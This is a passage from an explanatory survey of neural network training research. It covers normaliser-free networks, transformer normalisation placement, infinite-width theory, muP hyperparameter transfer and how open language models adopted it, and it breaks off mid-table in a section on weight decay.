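A year before SkipInit, Zhang and colleagues published a similar method, Fixup, which trains deep residual networks without normalisation by shrinking some starting weights and setting others to zero. De and Smith later showed why such methods work. They also tested which of Fixup's four changes were needed, and found that either of the two that shrink f(x) was enough by itself.

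### From an explanation to a faster network

Batch normalisation has drawbacks that make replacing it worthwhile. It takes extra memory and time, can behave differently in training and in use, and works poorly with very small batches. In *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021), Brock and colleagues, including De and Smith, built NFNets, a family of networks that doesn't use it.

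An NFNet block calculates in advance what a normalisation layer would have measured. Its output is

x + αf(x/β)

where α is usually 0.2 and β is the predicted standard deviation of x. The starting weights of f preserve variance, so each block adds α² = 0.04. If the variance starts at 1, the tenth block receives an input with variance 1.36 and divides it by 1.17.

ReLU also makes the activations for different photographs grow more alike with depth, because its outputs are never negative and so share a positive average. Batch normalisation subtracts this average. NFNets remove it by making the weights into each unit sum to zero, and then multiply the activations by a constant to restore their variance. For ReLU, the constant is √(2/(1 − 1/π)), or about 1.71, which follows from the variance of a bell curve after ReLU has set its negative values to zero. Brock and colleagues took this value from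 *Normalization Propagation*. The calculation is correct whether or not reducing internal covariate shift is a good reason to use it.

These changes came from an earlier paper by the same group. Networks with them matched ordinary batch-normalised residual networks at a batch size of 1,024, but not at 4,096. To make large batches work, Brock and colleagues limited the size of each unit's gradient relative to its weights. In plain gradient descent, a step changes the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times ‖g‖/‖w‖, the ratio of the gradient's length to the weights' length. When this ratio exceeds a limit, usually 0.01, they shrink the gradient until the ratio equals the limit. A unit with weights of length 2 and a gradient of length 0.1 has a ratio of 0.05, so its gradient shrinks to 0.02. They based the form of the rule on this reasoning about relative change, but chose the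 limit by experiment. They also found by experiment that the rule worked better when applied to single units than to whole layers.

NFNet-F1 reached 84.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the same as EfficientNet-B7, and trained 8.7 times faster. EfficientNets were the leading image classifiers of the time, and their designers had used an automated search to keep the number of parameters and arithmetic operations low. Most of NFNet-F1's speed-up did not come from removing batch normalisation, since putting it back made the NFNet designs only 20 to 40 per cent slower to train and slightly less accurate. Brock and colleagues had chosen layer shapes that run quickly on real chips, and F1 has twice as many parameters as B7. Heavier distortion of the training images also raised F1's accuracy from 82.2 to 84.7 per cent, whereas EfficientNets gained little from distortion beyond a certain point.

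Removing normalisation can therefore fairly be credited with the 20 to 40 per cent gain and with better stability at the largest sizes, where the batch-normalised versions failed to train. Normaliser-free residual networks also transferred better. When trained on 300 million other images and then on ImageNet, they beat batch-normalised ones in all 12 comparisons, typically by about one percentage point.

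Batch normalisation had been in use for five years when the explanation and the one-line method appeared together in 2020. The competitive networks followed within a year.

### Before or after the block

Language models mostly use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation mixes information between examples, which is a serious problem when a model has to predict the next token without seeing it. Layer normalisation, introduced in 2016, computes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer for a single input, so it does not depend on the batch.

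The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, alternates attention blocks, which move information between tokens, with blocks that process each token separately. Both kinds have residual connections. The original transformer of 2017 normalised after the addition, while GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, normalised the input to each block:

after (post-norm): Norm(x + f(x))

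before (pre-norm): x + f(Norm(x))

De and Smith's argument supports the second form, because it leaves a direct path for x. In the first form, if x and f(x) have equal variance at the start, normalising their sum divides both by about √2. A transformer with 12 layers has 24 such additions, so the original input shrinks to 1/4,096 of its size. De and Smith trained a similar version that divided by √2, and it did badly in deep image networks.

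In 2020, Xiong and colleagues analysed the gradients of post-norm and pre-norm transformers at initialisation. They found that post-norm transformers start with large gradients near the output, so a full-sized learning rate can destabilise training immediately. Engineers had dealt with this by using warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from near zero. Pre-norm transformers have better-behaved gradients, and the team could train them without warm-up. GPT-2 already used pre-norm, so the theory justified a choice engineers had made and gave others a reason to copy it.

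The same calculation also predicts that if each block adds about the same amount to a growing sum, later blocks contribute a smaller and smaller share. This helps at the start of training, but a finished model that behaves this way wastes much of its depth. In 2025, Sun and colleagues called this the "curse of depth" and traced it to pre-norm in trained language models. They proposed dividing the output of each normalisation layer by the square root of the layer's position, which slows the sum's growth. Peri-LN, another design discussed in 2025, normalises both the input and the output of each block.

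Transformers can also work without layer normalisation. Dynamic Tanh, published in 2025, replaces it with tanh(ax), where a is a learned number, followed by a learned scale and shift. The idea came from observing that the normalisation layers in trained transformers often map inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve. It was not derived from a theory of why such a curve should work.

### Normalising everything

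The normalised transformer, or nGPT, published by Loshchilov and colleagues in 2025, instead keeps the activations that pass between blocks at length 1 and rescales the vectors that make up its weight matrices to length 1 at every training step. Van Laarhoven had suggested rescaling the weights this way eight years earlier for a small image network. As his analysis would predict, nGPT does not need weight decay. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) reports that nGPT also needs no warm-up and trains considerably faster than a standard transformer.

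In nGPT, a block moves the current activations h part of the way towards its own output f:

h ← Norm(h + α(f − h))

At the start of training, α is 0.05, so each block moves h only 5 per cent of the way. The block is close to the identity, as in a deep batch-normalised residual network, but here the designers set the initial α directly and training then adjusts it.

Fixing the length of every vector might seem to settle the learning rate for models of any size. Shigida and colleagues found that it does not. The best learning rate for nGPT still changed with the width of the model and the length of training, so engineers could not simply tune a small model and reuse its settings. They proposed a revised version, νGPT, with these rules:

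- For a model k times wider, multiply the learning rate of the weights inside the blocks by k^(−3/4).
- For a model k times deeper, divide the starting value of α by k.
- For k times more training steps, multiply the overall learning rate by k^(−1/3).

With these rules, the best learning rate stayed nearly the same across widths, depths and training lengths. The final loss was only as good as that of a well-tuned nGPT or slightly better, so the main benefit is that tuning takes less compute.

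The rules combine theory and measurement. The power of −1/3 was fitted to experiments, and the depth rule follows earlier theoretical work on very deep networks. For width, muP would use k^(−1) for the weights inside the blocks, on the assumption that weights and activations align strongly during training. Shigida and colleagues measured this alignment in nGPT and found it only partial, which led them to use −3/4 instead. For a model four times wider, this lowers the learning rate to 35 per cent of its original value, compared with 25 per cent under muP.

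## Scaling a network's width without retuning it

The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) varied the width of a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units, and the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The widest network did very badly or diverged at the rate that suited the narrowest.

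muP largely removes this shift by changing the starting weights and learning rates with width. It came from the study of infinitely wide networks, yet the best-known early theory of how such networks train described ones whose internal features never change.

### A network with a fixed kernel

In 1994 Radford Neal showed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights is a Gaussian process, meaning its outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Other researchers extended this to deep networks in 2017 and 2018, but only before training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler worked out what happens during training.

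Suppose a network with output f takes a small gradient step on one example, x′. The step moves every weight, and each movement slightly alters the output for another input, x. Adding up these effects gives

change in f(x) ≈ −η × K(x, x′) × χ

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w), summed over all weights w

where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for x′. The function K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If K is large for two photographs, training on one has a large effect on the output for the other.

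In an ordinary network, the kernel K depends on the random starting weights and changes as training updates them. Jacot's group proved that at infinite width, K is the same for every random draw and stays constant throughout training. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinear function and training in infinitesimally small steps.

With a constant kernel and a squared-error loss, the equations of training have an exact solution. The error splits into components that each shrink as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the component's own rate. A component with λ = 1 falls to 37 per cent of its starting size after one unit of time, while one with λ = 0.01 takes 100 units to fall as far. If every λ is positive, training reaches the lowest possible loss, even though the loss is a complicated function of the weights.

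A network with one hidden layer and a single input shows why the kernel stays fixed. Write its output as

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ vᵢφ(uᵢx)

where n is the width and the starting values of u and v are about 1 in size. The gradient for each uᵢ contains the factor 1/√n, so one step at a learning rate of 1 changes each unit's activation by only about 1/√n. At a width of 10,000, that is about 1 per cent. The output still changes noticeably, because the n small changes all move it in the same direction. Each is about 1/√n and the sum carries another factor of 1/√n, so the total is n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1.

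An infinitely wide network of this kind can therefore fit its training data without any of its features changing. That makes it a poor model of pretraining, in which a network learns features on one task that are useful for others.

### A limit in which features move

Also in 2018, four groups (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; Sirignano and Spiliopoulos) studied a different limit of the same network. They divided the sum by n instead of √n:

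f(x) = (1/n) × Σ vᵢφ(uᵢx)

To compensate for the smaller gradients, the learning rate is n times as large. The gradient for uᵢ is about 1/n, so each activation now changes by about 1/n × n = 1, however wide the network is. The output changes by n × 1 × 1/n = 1, as before. Both networks learn at a reasonable speed, but in this one the features also change.

Researchers call this the mean-field limit. The name is confusing because Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues also used mean-field theory, but to study signals in random networks before training. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a follow-up to *Quick Paper Review*, reports that for a few years the training version covered only networks with one hidden layer, and it was unclear how to extend it to deeper ones.

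### Sorting the ways to scale a network

The NTK and mean-field limits differ only in a few factors that depend on n. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) worked out how every other choice of these factors would affect a network of any depth. They wrote the weights in each layer as n^(−a) × w, drew the starting values of w with variance n^(−2b), and trained with a learning rate of η × n^(−c). Each layer has its own a and b, and all layers share c.

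These exponents determine a number r such that training changes the features in the last hidden layer by about n^(−r). As the network gets wider, the features grow without bound if r is negative, and the changes shrink toward zero if r is positive. If r is zero, the size of the changes does not depend on width. The outputs can also grow without bound, or fail to change at all if the learning rate is too small.

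Yang and Hu proved that, for every choice under which training is stable and changes the outputs, the network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. They defined the two outcomes separately, so the result is not true by definition. For example, it rules out any choice in this family that keeps the features frozen while the outputs follow a more complicated equation involving the outputs alone. Simon and colleagues call this contrast "lazy vs. rich learning".

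Three choices show the main possibilities for plain gradient descent:

| Setting | Standard, with a reduced learning rate | NTK | muP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on input weights | 1 | 1 | √n |
| Multiplier on hidden weights | 1 | 1/√n | 1 |
| Multiplier on output weights | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Starting variance, input weights | 1 | 1 | 1/n |
| Starting variance, hidden weights | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
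| Starting variance, output weights | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Learning rate | 1/n | 1 | 1 |
| Change in features | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 |

The standard parametrisation, usually the default in software libraries, keeps signals the same size at the start of training. With a fixed learning rate, however, a single step makes the outputs grow without bound as the width n increases. The learning rate therefore has to shrink as 1/n, which means that training no longer changes the features in the infinite-width limit. On CIFAR-10, Yang and Hu confirmed that the highest usable learning rate fell as 1/n under standard scaling and stayed constant under muP. The theorem applies only to the limit, and standard networks of ordinary width do learn features.

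Dividing the outputs by √n and keeping the learning rate constant is enough to make the last hidden layer learn features. But the first layer's activations still change by only about 1/n, so it barely learns. Yang and Hu solved this by multiplying the input weights by √n and reducing their initial variance to 1/n. This keeps the signal the same size but makes each training step affect the first layer n times as much.

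The result is the maximal update parametrisation, or muP. In the infinite-width limit, every layer's updates affect the network as much as they can without making it diverge. Among the stable parametrisations in the family, only muP has this property and also lets changes in the features reach the output through the initial output weights. With one hidden layer, muP gives the mean-field limit.

To handle deep networks, Yang and Hu used Tensor Programs, a technique Yang had developed in earlier papers. It expresses a training run as a series of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each entry. In a very wide network, the entries of an activation vector look like nearly independent draws from one distribution, even after several steps of training. One can therefore track that distribution from step to step instead of thousands of individual activations.

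They calculated the limits exactly for two small tasks, learning word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and recognising characters from a few examples. On both, the infinitely wide network that learned features did better than the NTK limit and finite networks. The finite networks approached its performance as they got wider. The embeddings from feature learning separated American cities from states, while those from the NTK limit were essentially random.

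### What one step of Adam does to a wide layer

The 2020 analysis covered plain gradient descent, but the rule for Adam follows from a short calculation. Let y be the weighted sum of a hidden unit's n inputs x₁ … xₙ, each about 1 in size. The variance rule for starting weights makes each weight about 1/√n in size. The random terms in the sum mostly cancel, so y is also about 1.

The gradient for weight wⱼ is δxⱼ, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to y. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so every weight moves by about η, in a direction that depends on the sign of its gradient:

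Δwⱼ ≈ −η × sign(δ) × sign(xⱼ)

When the same input comes up again, y has changed by

Δy = Σ Δwⱼxⱼ ≈ −η × sign(δ) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

These terms all have the same sign, so they don't cancel and the change grows in proportion to n. With a learning rate of 0.001 and inputs of size 1, one step changes y by 0.256 at width 256 and by 4.1 at width 4,096. The learning rate for hidden weights must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n. A rate of 0.0000625 brings the change at width 4,096 back to 0.256.

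New inputs are rarely identical to old ones, but the argument holds as long as they are similar enough for the changes to add up. If they were unrelated, the changes would grow as √n, and the learning rate would only have to shrink as 1/√n. The exponent of −3/4 that Shigida and colleagues chose for nGPT lies between the exponents for these two cases.

The input layer of a language model needs no adjustment under Adam. Each token selects one column of the embedding matrix, so no sum gets longer as the network widens. Biases (constants added to each unit's sum) need no adjustment either.

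Each output adds up n features, so the output layer's learning rate must shrink as 1/n. Its starting weights must also be smaller, of size 1/n instead of the standard 1/√n. Training moves the features in directions that line up with the output weights, so the n feature changes would together alter the output by about √n at the standard size, but only by about 1 at the smaller size.

Attention blocks compare two tokens by multiplying two lists of d numbers, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding up the products. Engineers normally divide this sum by √d, which is right if the query and key are unrelated. During training they become related, and the sum then grows in proportion to d, so muP divides by d instead.

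These are the full rules from *Tensor Programs V*, with the standard rule in brackets where it differs:

| Part of the network | Starting variance | Adam learning rate | Learning rate for plain gradient descent | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and biases | constant | constant | n (constant) | 1 |
| Hidden weights | 1/n | 1/n (constant) | constant | 1 |
| Output weights | 1/n² (1/n) | 1/n (constant) | 1/n (constant) | 1 |
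| Attention scores | – | – | – | 1/d (1/√d) |

The entries for plain gradient descent differ from those in the 2020 version because they use separate learning rates instead of multipliers on the weights, but the two versions train identically. A third version divides the outputs by n and keeps the output layer's learning rate and starting variance constant. The team's software package uses this version, which lets the input and output layers share one set of embeddings, as many language models do.

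### From width 256 to width 4,096

Suppose an engineer tunes a transformer of width 256 with four attention heads (parallel attention units that split the width between them) and finds that a learning rate of 0.004 works best. The final model has a width of 4,096, which is 16 times as large. If the rules match standard practice at the small width, the settings change as follows:

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
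|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embeddings and biases | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | 0.004 | 0.00025 |
| Learning rate, output weights | 0.004 | 0.00025 |
| Starting standard deviation, hidden weights | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| Starting standard deviation, output weights | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| Divisor for attention scores | 8 | 128 |
| Adam's ε | 10⁻⁸ | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The starting spread of the embeddings, the momentum settings, the limit on gradient size and the shape of the learning-rate schedule stay the same. With four attention heads at both widths, the size of each head grows from 64 to 1,024, so the attention divisor grows 16-fold, from 8 to 128. Under the usual square-root rule, it would grow only to 32. If the larger model has 64 heads of size 64, the divisor stays at 8.

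Dividing the whole network's learning rate by 16 would not have the same effect, because the embeddings would then learn 16 times too slowly. In standard wide transformers, a learning rate low enough to keep the outputs and attention scores from growing too large is too low for the embeddings. muP should therefore produce a better wide model than standard scaling, even when the learning rate for standard scaling is carefully tuned, and it did in a test at width 8,192.

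### Does the best setting stay the same?

If the loss, as a function of the scaled settings, approaches a fixed curve as width grows, the best scaled settings also approach fixed values. An engineer can search for them on a small model, called a proxy, and reuse them on a wider one. *Tensor Programs V* introduced this procedure and tested it widely.

In the image classifier, the best learning rate under muP was about the same at every width up to 8,192. Small transformers trained on Wikipedia text gave a similar result. Wider networks also did at least as well as narrower ones with the same settings, which was not true under standard scaling. To test this further, the team trained four-layer language models with widths from 256 to 32,768. Except for a brief early period, wider models did at least as well as narrower ones throughout training, though the team ran each width only once.

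The fairest comparison with ordinary tuning used a translation model with 40 million parameters. The same amount of computing was enough to try 64 combinations of settings on a proxy with 4 million parameters or 5 on the full model. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 with direct tuning. Reliability differed more, with a quarter of the direct searches scoring 33.62 or less and a quarter of the proxy searches scoring 35.27 or less. Copying settings from the small model under standard scaling made training diverge.

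Standard scaling sometimes did only slightly worse than muP. In an ImageNet test, the team tuned a residual network at an eighth of its width and reused the settings at full width. Accuracy was 77.16 per cent with muP and 76.75 per cent with standard scaling.

The theory covered only transfer across width. In experiments with transformers, the best settings also carried over fairly well to greater depth, larger batches, longer sequences and longer training, provided the proxy was not too small. The suggested minimum was a width of 256, 4 layers, batches of 32 sequences, sequences of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. The best initial spread of the weights did not transfer well across depth, and transfer across depth failed for post-norm transformers.

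The learning rate, momentum, schedule, starting weights and fixed multipliers all transferred across width. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not transfer well, because how much of them a model needs depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, and muP doesn't account for the amount of data. For the same reason, muP may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets.

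### BERT and GPT-3 through small proxies

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns to fill in missing words. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned it by trying 256 combinations of six settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy. Each run took 100,000 steps, a tenth of full training. They used the results for both the 110-million-parameter version of BERT and the 350-million-parameter version, BERT-large. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

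| BERT-large | Published settings | Settings from the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| MNLI accuracy (whether one sentence implies another) | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| QQP accuracy (whether two questions mean the same) | 90.9% | 91.4% |

The published settings came from Nvidia's Megatron project, and the team considered them well tuned. But the proxy search also covered multipliers that engineers do not usually tune. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning more settings, which is practical because the proxy takes little compute, and not from the scaling rules.

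The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The proxy had the same number of layers but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, which left it with about 40 million parameters. The team ran 350 trials on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion. Training cost is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search cost

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

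or about 7 per cent of the full run. The search chose a learning rate of 0.006 and starting weights 2.5 times their normal size. It also multiplied the embeddings by 10. Most other settings made little difference.

The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. On most benchmarks it was about as good as the published 13-billion-parameter model. However, the comparison with the new run has several flaws. By mistake, that baseline encoded word positions differently from the muP model. The baseline also used 16-bit numbers, while the muP model used 32-bit numbers because training with 16-bit numbers kept diverging as very small gradients rounded to zero. The learning-rate schedules differed too. The experiment is good evidence that settings from a 40-million-parameter model can work in one 168 times larger, but it doesn't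 show how much of the improvement came from muP.

The rules can also convert a large model's settings to a small one for debugging. When a transformer of width 8,192 diverged mid-training, the team converted its settings to width 256 and reproduced the failure. They quickly traced the problem in the small model to exploding attention scores, and later confirmed the same cause in the large model. In a separate project, a 6-billion-parameter model kept becoming unstable. Engineers reproduced the problem in a 100-million-parameter model and solved it by retuning that smaller model.

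### Would a toy network have been enough?

*Quick Paper Review* argued that engineers could have derived muP from a simple toy model. *Tensor Programs V* in fact includes one, with n hidden units and no nonlinear function:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) × x

Write the sum as v·u. Under standard scaling, each u is about 1 in size and each v about 1/√n. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ is a number that does not grow with width. The output becomes

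f(x) = (v·u + θ u·u + θ v·v + θ² u·v) × x

u·u is a sum of n squares, each about 1, so it is about n, and the output grows without bound as the network widens. muP makes each entry of v about 1/n, divides the learning rate for v by n and multiplies the learning rate for u by n. The two problem terms become θ u·u/n and θ n v·v, which are both about θ at any width.

The history partly supports the objection. The team tuned GPT-3 with rules for Adam that rested on short calculations like the ones above, and left the proof for later. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the formal classification to adaptive optimisers such as Adam the following year.

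The toy network gives no reason to replace Glorot and Bengio's rule from 2010, which also keeps its output under control. That rule makes both u and v about 1/√n in size, so u·u and v·v are both about 1. In a network with layer or batch normalisation, however, the outputs blow up with width under Glorot and Bengio's rule but not under muP. The toy network also has no n-by-n hidden weight matrix, so it can't be used to derive the rule for hidden weights. Yang and Hu explained that rule using a network with two hidden layers.

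The short calculations also ignore the dependence between weights and activations, which arises because gradients travel back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. For example, if A is a random matrix whose entries have variance 1/n, multiplying a vector of ones by the transpose of A and then by A gives entries that average 1. They would average 0 if the two matrices were independent. The typical size of the entries still does not depend on n, so the short calculation gives the right exponent in this case. The general theorems show that such calculations remain valid over many training steps and in most architectures.

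They also make it possible to rule out alternatives, whereas a toy model can only show that a particular rule works. Under any other stable rule in the 2020 family that learns features, some of the weights effectively stay at their starting values in the limit, so their learning rate stops mattering. Yang, Hu and colleagues argued from this that only muP can transfer every learning rate across width.

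The forum reviewer has since become more sympathetic. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer traces Tensor Programs back to the work on signal propagation and credits the field with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice, but still doubts that anyone has explained why trained networks do well on new data. Someone who already suspected that each layer needed its own scaling rule could have found muP's exponents with a page of algebra, but researchers came to suspect it by asking why the NTK limit failed to learn features.

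### Why small models are wide enough

The limit theorems do not explain why a width of 256 is enough. They would if a network that narrow already behaved like an infinitely wide one, but then a larger network would compute almost the same function, and in practice it has a much lower loss. Its best learning rate is still nearly the same, so the best settings must stabilize at much smaller widths than the loss does. *Tensor Programs V* describes this as a theoretical puzzle and leaves it open.

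The theorems also assume a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity. Real language models train for far more steps than their layers have units, so the proofs do not cover them.

Some differences between narrow and infinitely wide networks are easy to remove. Under muP, the outputs of an infinitely wide network start at zero, but those of a narrow proxy start at small random values, which can make it train differently. Setting the output weights to zero at the start makes the proxy's outputs start at zero too. Very small attention heads make the search results noisy, so the team recommended keeping the head size at about 32 or more even in a narrow proxy. Transfer was also less accurate with tanh than with ReLU, because activations fluctuate more in narrow networks and reach the flat ends of the tanh curve more often.

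In 2024 Noci and colleagues offered a partial explanation for why the best learning rate stays similar across widths under muP. They measured the sharpest curvature of the loss, which limits the learning rate in the one-weight example. Under muP, this curvature changed in nearly the same way during training at different widths, even though the loss did not. Under NTK scaling, the way it changed depended on width. Networks of different widths may therefore have similar best learning rates under muP because they have similar limits on stable ones.

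Hayou proved in 2025 that the best learning rate under muP approaches a non-zero constant as width grows. The proof covers only networks without nonlinear functions. The same year, Ghosh and colleagues proposed that the reduction in loss from training has two parts. One is almost the same at every width and largely determines the best settings, while the other grows with width but has little effect on them. They also constructed artificial problems in which tuning a small model under muP was no better than tuning the large one directly, so muP alone doesn't guarantee that tuning a small model will save computation.

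## Width scaling in real training runs: who uses it and where it fails

Several developers of open language models have published the muP-style rules they trained with. The evidence that the largest commercial models use such rules is indirect. Some developers fit curves to small runs instead. Most independent tests support lower learning rates for wider layers, but the people who ran them disagree about why this works and how much of muP is necessary.

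### Models whose developers published their rules

Cerebras-GPT appeared in April 2023, about a year after *Tensor Programs V*. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras-GPT among the language models that used variants of muP, along with LLM360 (2023), MiniCPM (2024), Falcon-H1 (2025) and Cohere's Command A (2025).

YuLan-Mini, a model with 2.42 billion parameters from Renmin University of China, followed in December 2024. In their technical report, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *YuLan-Mini*, compare their settings with those of two earlier models. Here m is the model's width divided by the proxy's, L is the number of layers and d is the size of an attention head:

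| Setting | Cerebras-GPT | MiniCPM | YuLan-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden weights | base / m | base / m | base / m |
| Divisor for attention scores | d | √d | √d |
| Multiplier on the outputs | 1/m | 1/m | 1 |
| Multiplier on the embeddings | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Multiplier on each block's output | 1 | 1.4/√L | 1.4/√L |

Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM and YuLan-Mini all divide the hidden learning rate by m, which is muP's main rule for Adam. Only Cerebras-GPT follows muP's rule for attention, and YuLan-Mini also leaves out the output multiplier. MiniCPM and YuLan-Mini add a correction for depth, which the original theory doesn't cover. So developers who say they use muP may mean quite different sets of rules.

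The YuLan-Mini team turned to muP after choosing settings on a proxy with 50 million parameters and finding that training was unstable at full size, even with starting weights that kept signals under control. muP helped, though the loss still jumped at large learning rates. The team suspected that muP controls the early part of training but not the drift that builds up over a long run. Their network was only 1,920 units wide, and their run took about 262,000 updates (1.08 trillion tokens at 4.12 million per batch).

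Multiplying each weight matrix by an extra learned number solved the problem. Normalising the queries and keys in the attention blocks also worked in tests, but it made training 34 per cent slower with the software used.

### The largest models

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report cites a key muP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote, so OpenAI plausibly used the method, but the citation doesn't prove it. Kosson and colleagues also report that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that the model used muP. But such files describe how a finished model computes its outputs, and they usually leave out the learning rates used to train it.

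For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta used an in-house technique called MetaP. The name suggests that it is related to muP, and Kosson and colleagues think Meta likely scaled learning rates in a similar way, but Meta has not published the details. In all three cases, there are good reasons to suspect muP or something close to it, but there is no published recipe to check.

Other developers keep standard starting weights and fit a power law for the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) puts DeepSeek's 2024 language model in this group, along with the formula Li and colleagues fitted to 3,700 models in 2025. Yandex also used fitted laws for AliceAI in 2026. Some teams have therefore trained serious models without muP, and adoption alone can't show that muP is the better method.

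### muP's learning rates with ordinary starting weights

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested muP against its alternatives by training tens of thousands of transformers. The experiments combined four parametrisations with three optimisers at 14 widths, from 128 to 16,384. The models all had 8 transformer blocks and ranged from about 10 million to 26.8 billion parameters.

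Settings transferred under every parametrisation once each type of layer had its own learning rate. Under Adam, the best combination was muP's learning rates with standard starting weights, so the output weights started larger than under muP. Everett and colleagues also gave each layer type its own constant multiplier, tuned on small models and reused on large ones, and this improved the results substantially.

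Yang and Hu's theory rules out this combination because it assumes that changes in the features line up with the initial output weights. Everett and colleagues dropped that assumption and measured alignment on a scale where 0.5 means a layer's weights and inputs are unrelated and 1 means they line up fully. In the output layer, alignment peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 under standard scaling and above 0.9 under muP, and it changed a lot during training. But the measurement covers the whole layer, so it doesn't isolate the alignment between feature changes and initial weights that the theory relies on.

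The tests also exposed a problem with ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. Gradients shrink as networks get wider, so a fixed ε eventually becomes large relative to them and makes the updates too small. Everett and colleagues proposed Adam-atan2, a version of Adam without ε. After they dealt with this problem, parametrisations that are equivalent in theory performed about equally well in practice.

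The runs were short for models of this size. Each model trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 6.6 billion tokens in total. That is one token for every four parameters in the largest model, while SmolLM3 trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter. When Everett and colleagues trained larger models for longer, the results suggested that learning rates should fall more steeply with width. The main experiments also omitted weight decay, which turned out to be important. The study supports muP's learning rates, but not the claim that muP alone allows transfer, and it casts doubt on the need for smaller output weights.

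### Why standard networks don't blow up

Engineers successfully train wide standard networks, even though, according to infinite-width theory, a very wide one with a single learning rate either diverges or stops learning features. In practice, the best learning rate often falls only as about 1/√n with width n, instead of 1/n.

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, trace the difference to the loss function. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the error in the output, so a large output produces a large gradient, which can make the next output larger still. Language models instead use cross-entropy, the negative log probability described earlier. Its gradient with respect to each output is

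predicted probability − target

where the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. This difference always lies between −1 and 1, however large the outputs become, so they can grow without destabilising the rest of the network.

For plain gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to n^(−α), Haas and colleagues proved that there are three regimes under cross-entropy:

- With α of at least 1, everything stays stable.
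- With α between 1/2 and 1, the outputs grow as n^(1−α), but the activations and gradients stay under control.
- With α below 1/2, the activations and gradients also blow up.

At α = 1/2, the hidden layers keep learning features at any width. For a network 64 times wider, the learning rate falls by a factor of 8 instead of 64, and the outputs grow by a factor of 8. Squared error has no middle regime. The proof covers simple networks and a fixed number of training steps, but experiments with Adam and small GPT models also supported the view that the loss function matters.

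This better explains why Everett's combination can work. The outputs may grow as the theory predicts, but with cross-entropy the growth does little harm to stability. It can still shift the best learning rate. On image datasets, Haas and colleagues found that the learning rate didn't transfer reliably under Everett's rule. They kept most of the infinite-width explanation but corrected what it implied about ordinary training. muP's smaller output weights may still be useful outside language modelling.

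### Weight decay takes over

Several groups had noticed that muP's learning rates transferred well with one version of weight decay and badly with another. PyTorch's AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. When muP lowers η for a wider network, it also weakens weight decay. Independent weight decay avoids this by multiplying the weights by 1 − λ or, in PyTorch, by raising λ as η falls to keep ηλ constant.

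Kosson and colleagues confirmed the difference on Llama-style models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. The best base learning rate was about the same across widths with independent weight decay, but not with the PyTorch default.

To explain why, they compared how much each update changes a layer's weights with how much it changes the layer's outputs:

relative change in outputs = r × relative change in weights

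Here r measures how much more strongly the update lines up with the layer's inputs than the existing weights do. At the start of training, the weights are random and barely line up with the inputs, while the update is computed from those inputs and lines up well. muP assumes that r grows as √n throughout training. In a layer 16 times wider, r would be four times as large, so the relative change in weights should be four times smaller. The starting weights are also four times smaller, so Adam's learning rate must be 16 times smaller.

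In the experiments, r fell to about 1 early in training, whatever the width. From then on, layers of every width needed the same relative change in weights. Once updates and weight decay balance, as in van Laarhoven's analysis, the relative change is proportional to √(ηλ). For a model 16 times wider, the two versions then differ by a factor of four:

| | Learning rate | λ in PyTorch | Relative change in weights, later in training |
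|---|---|---|---|
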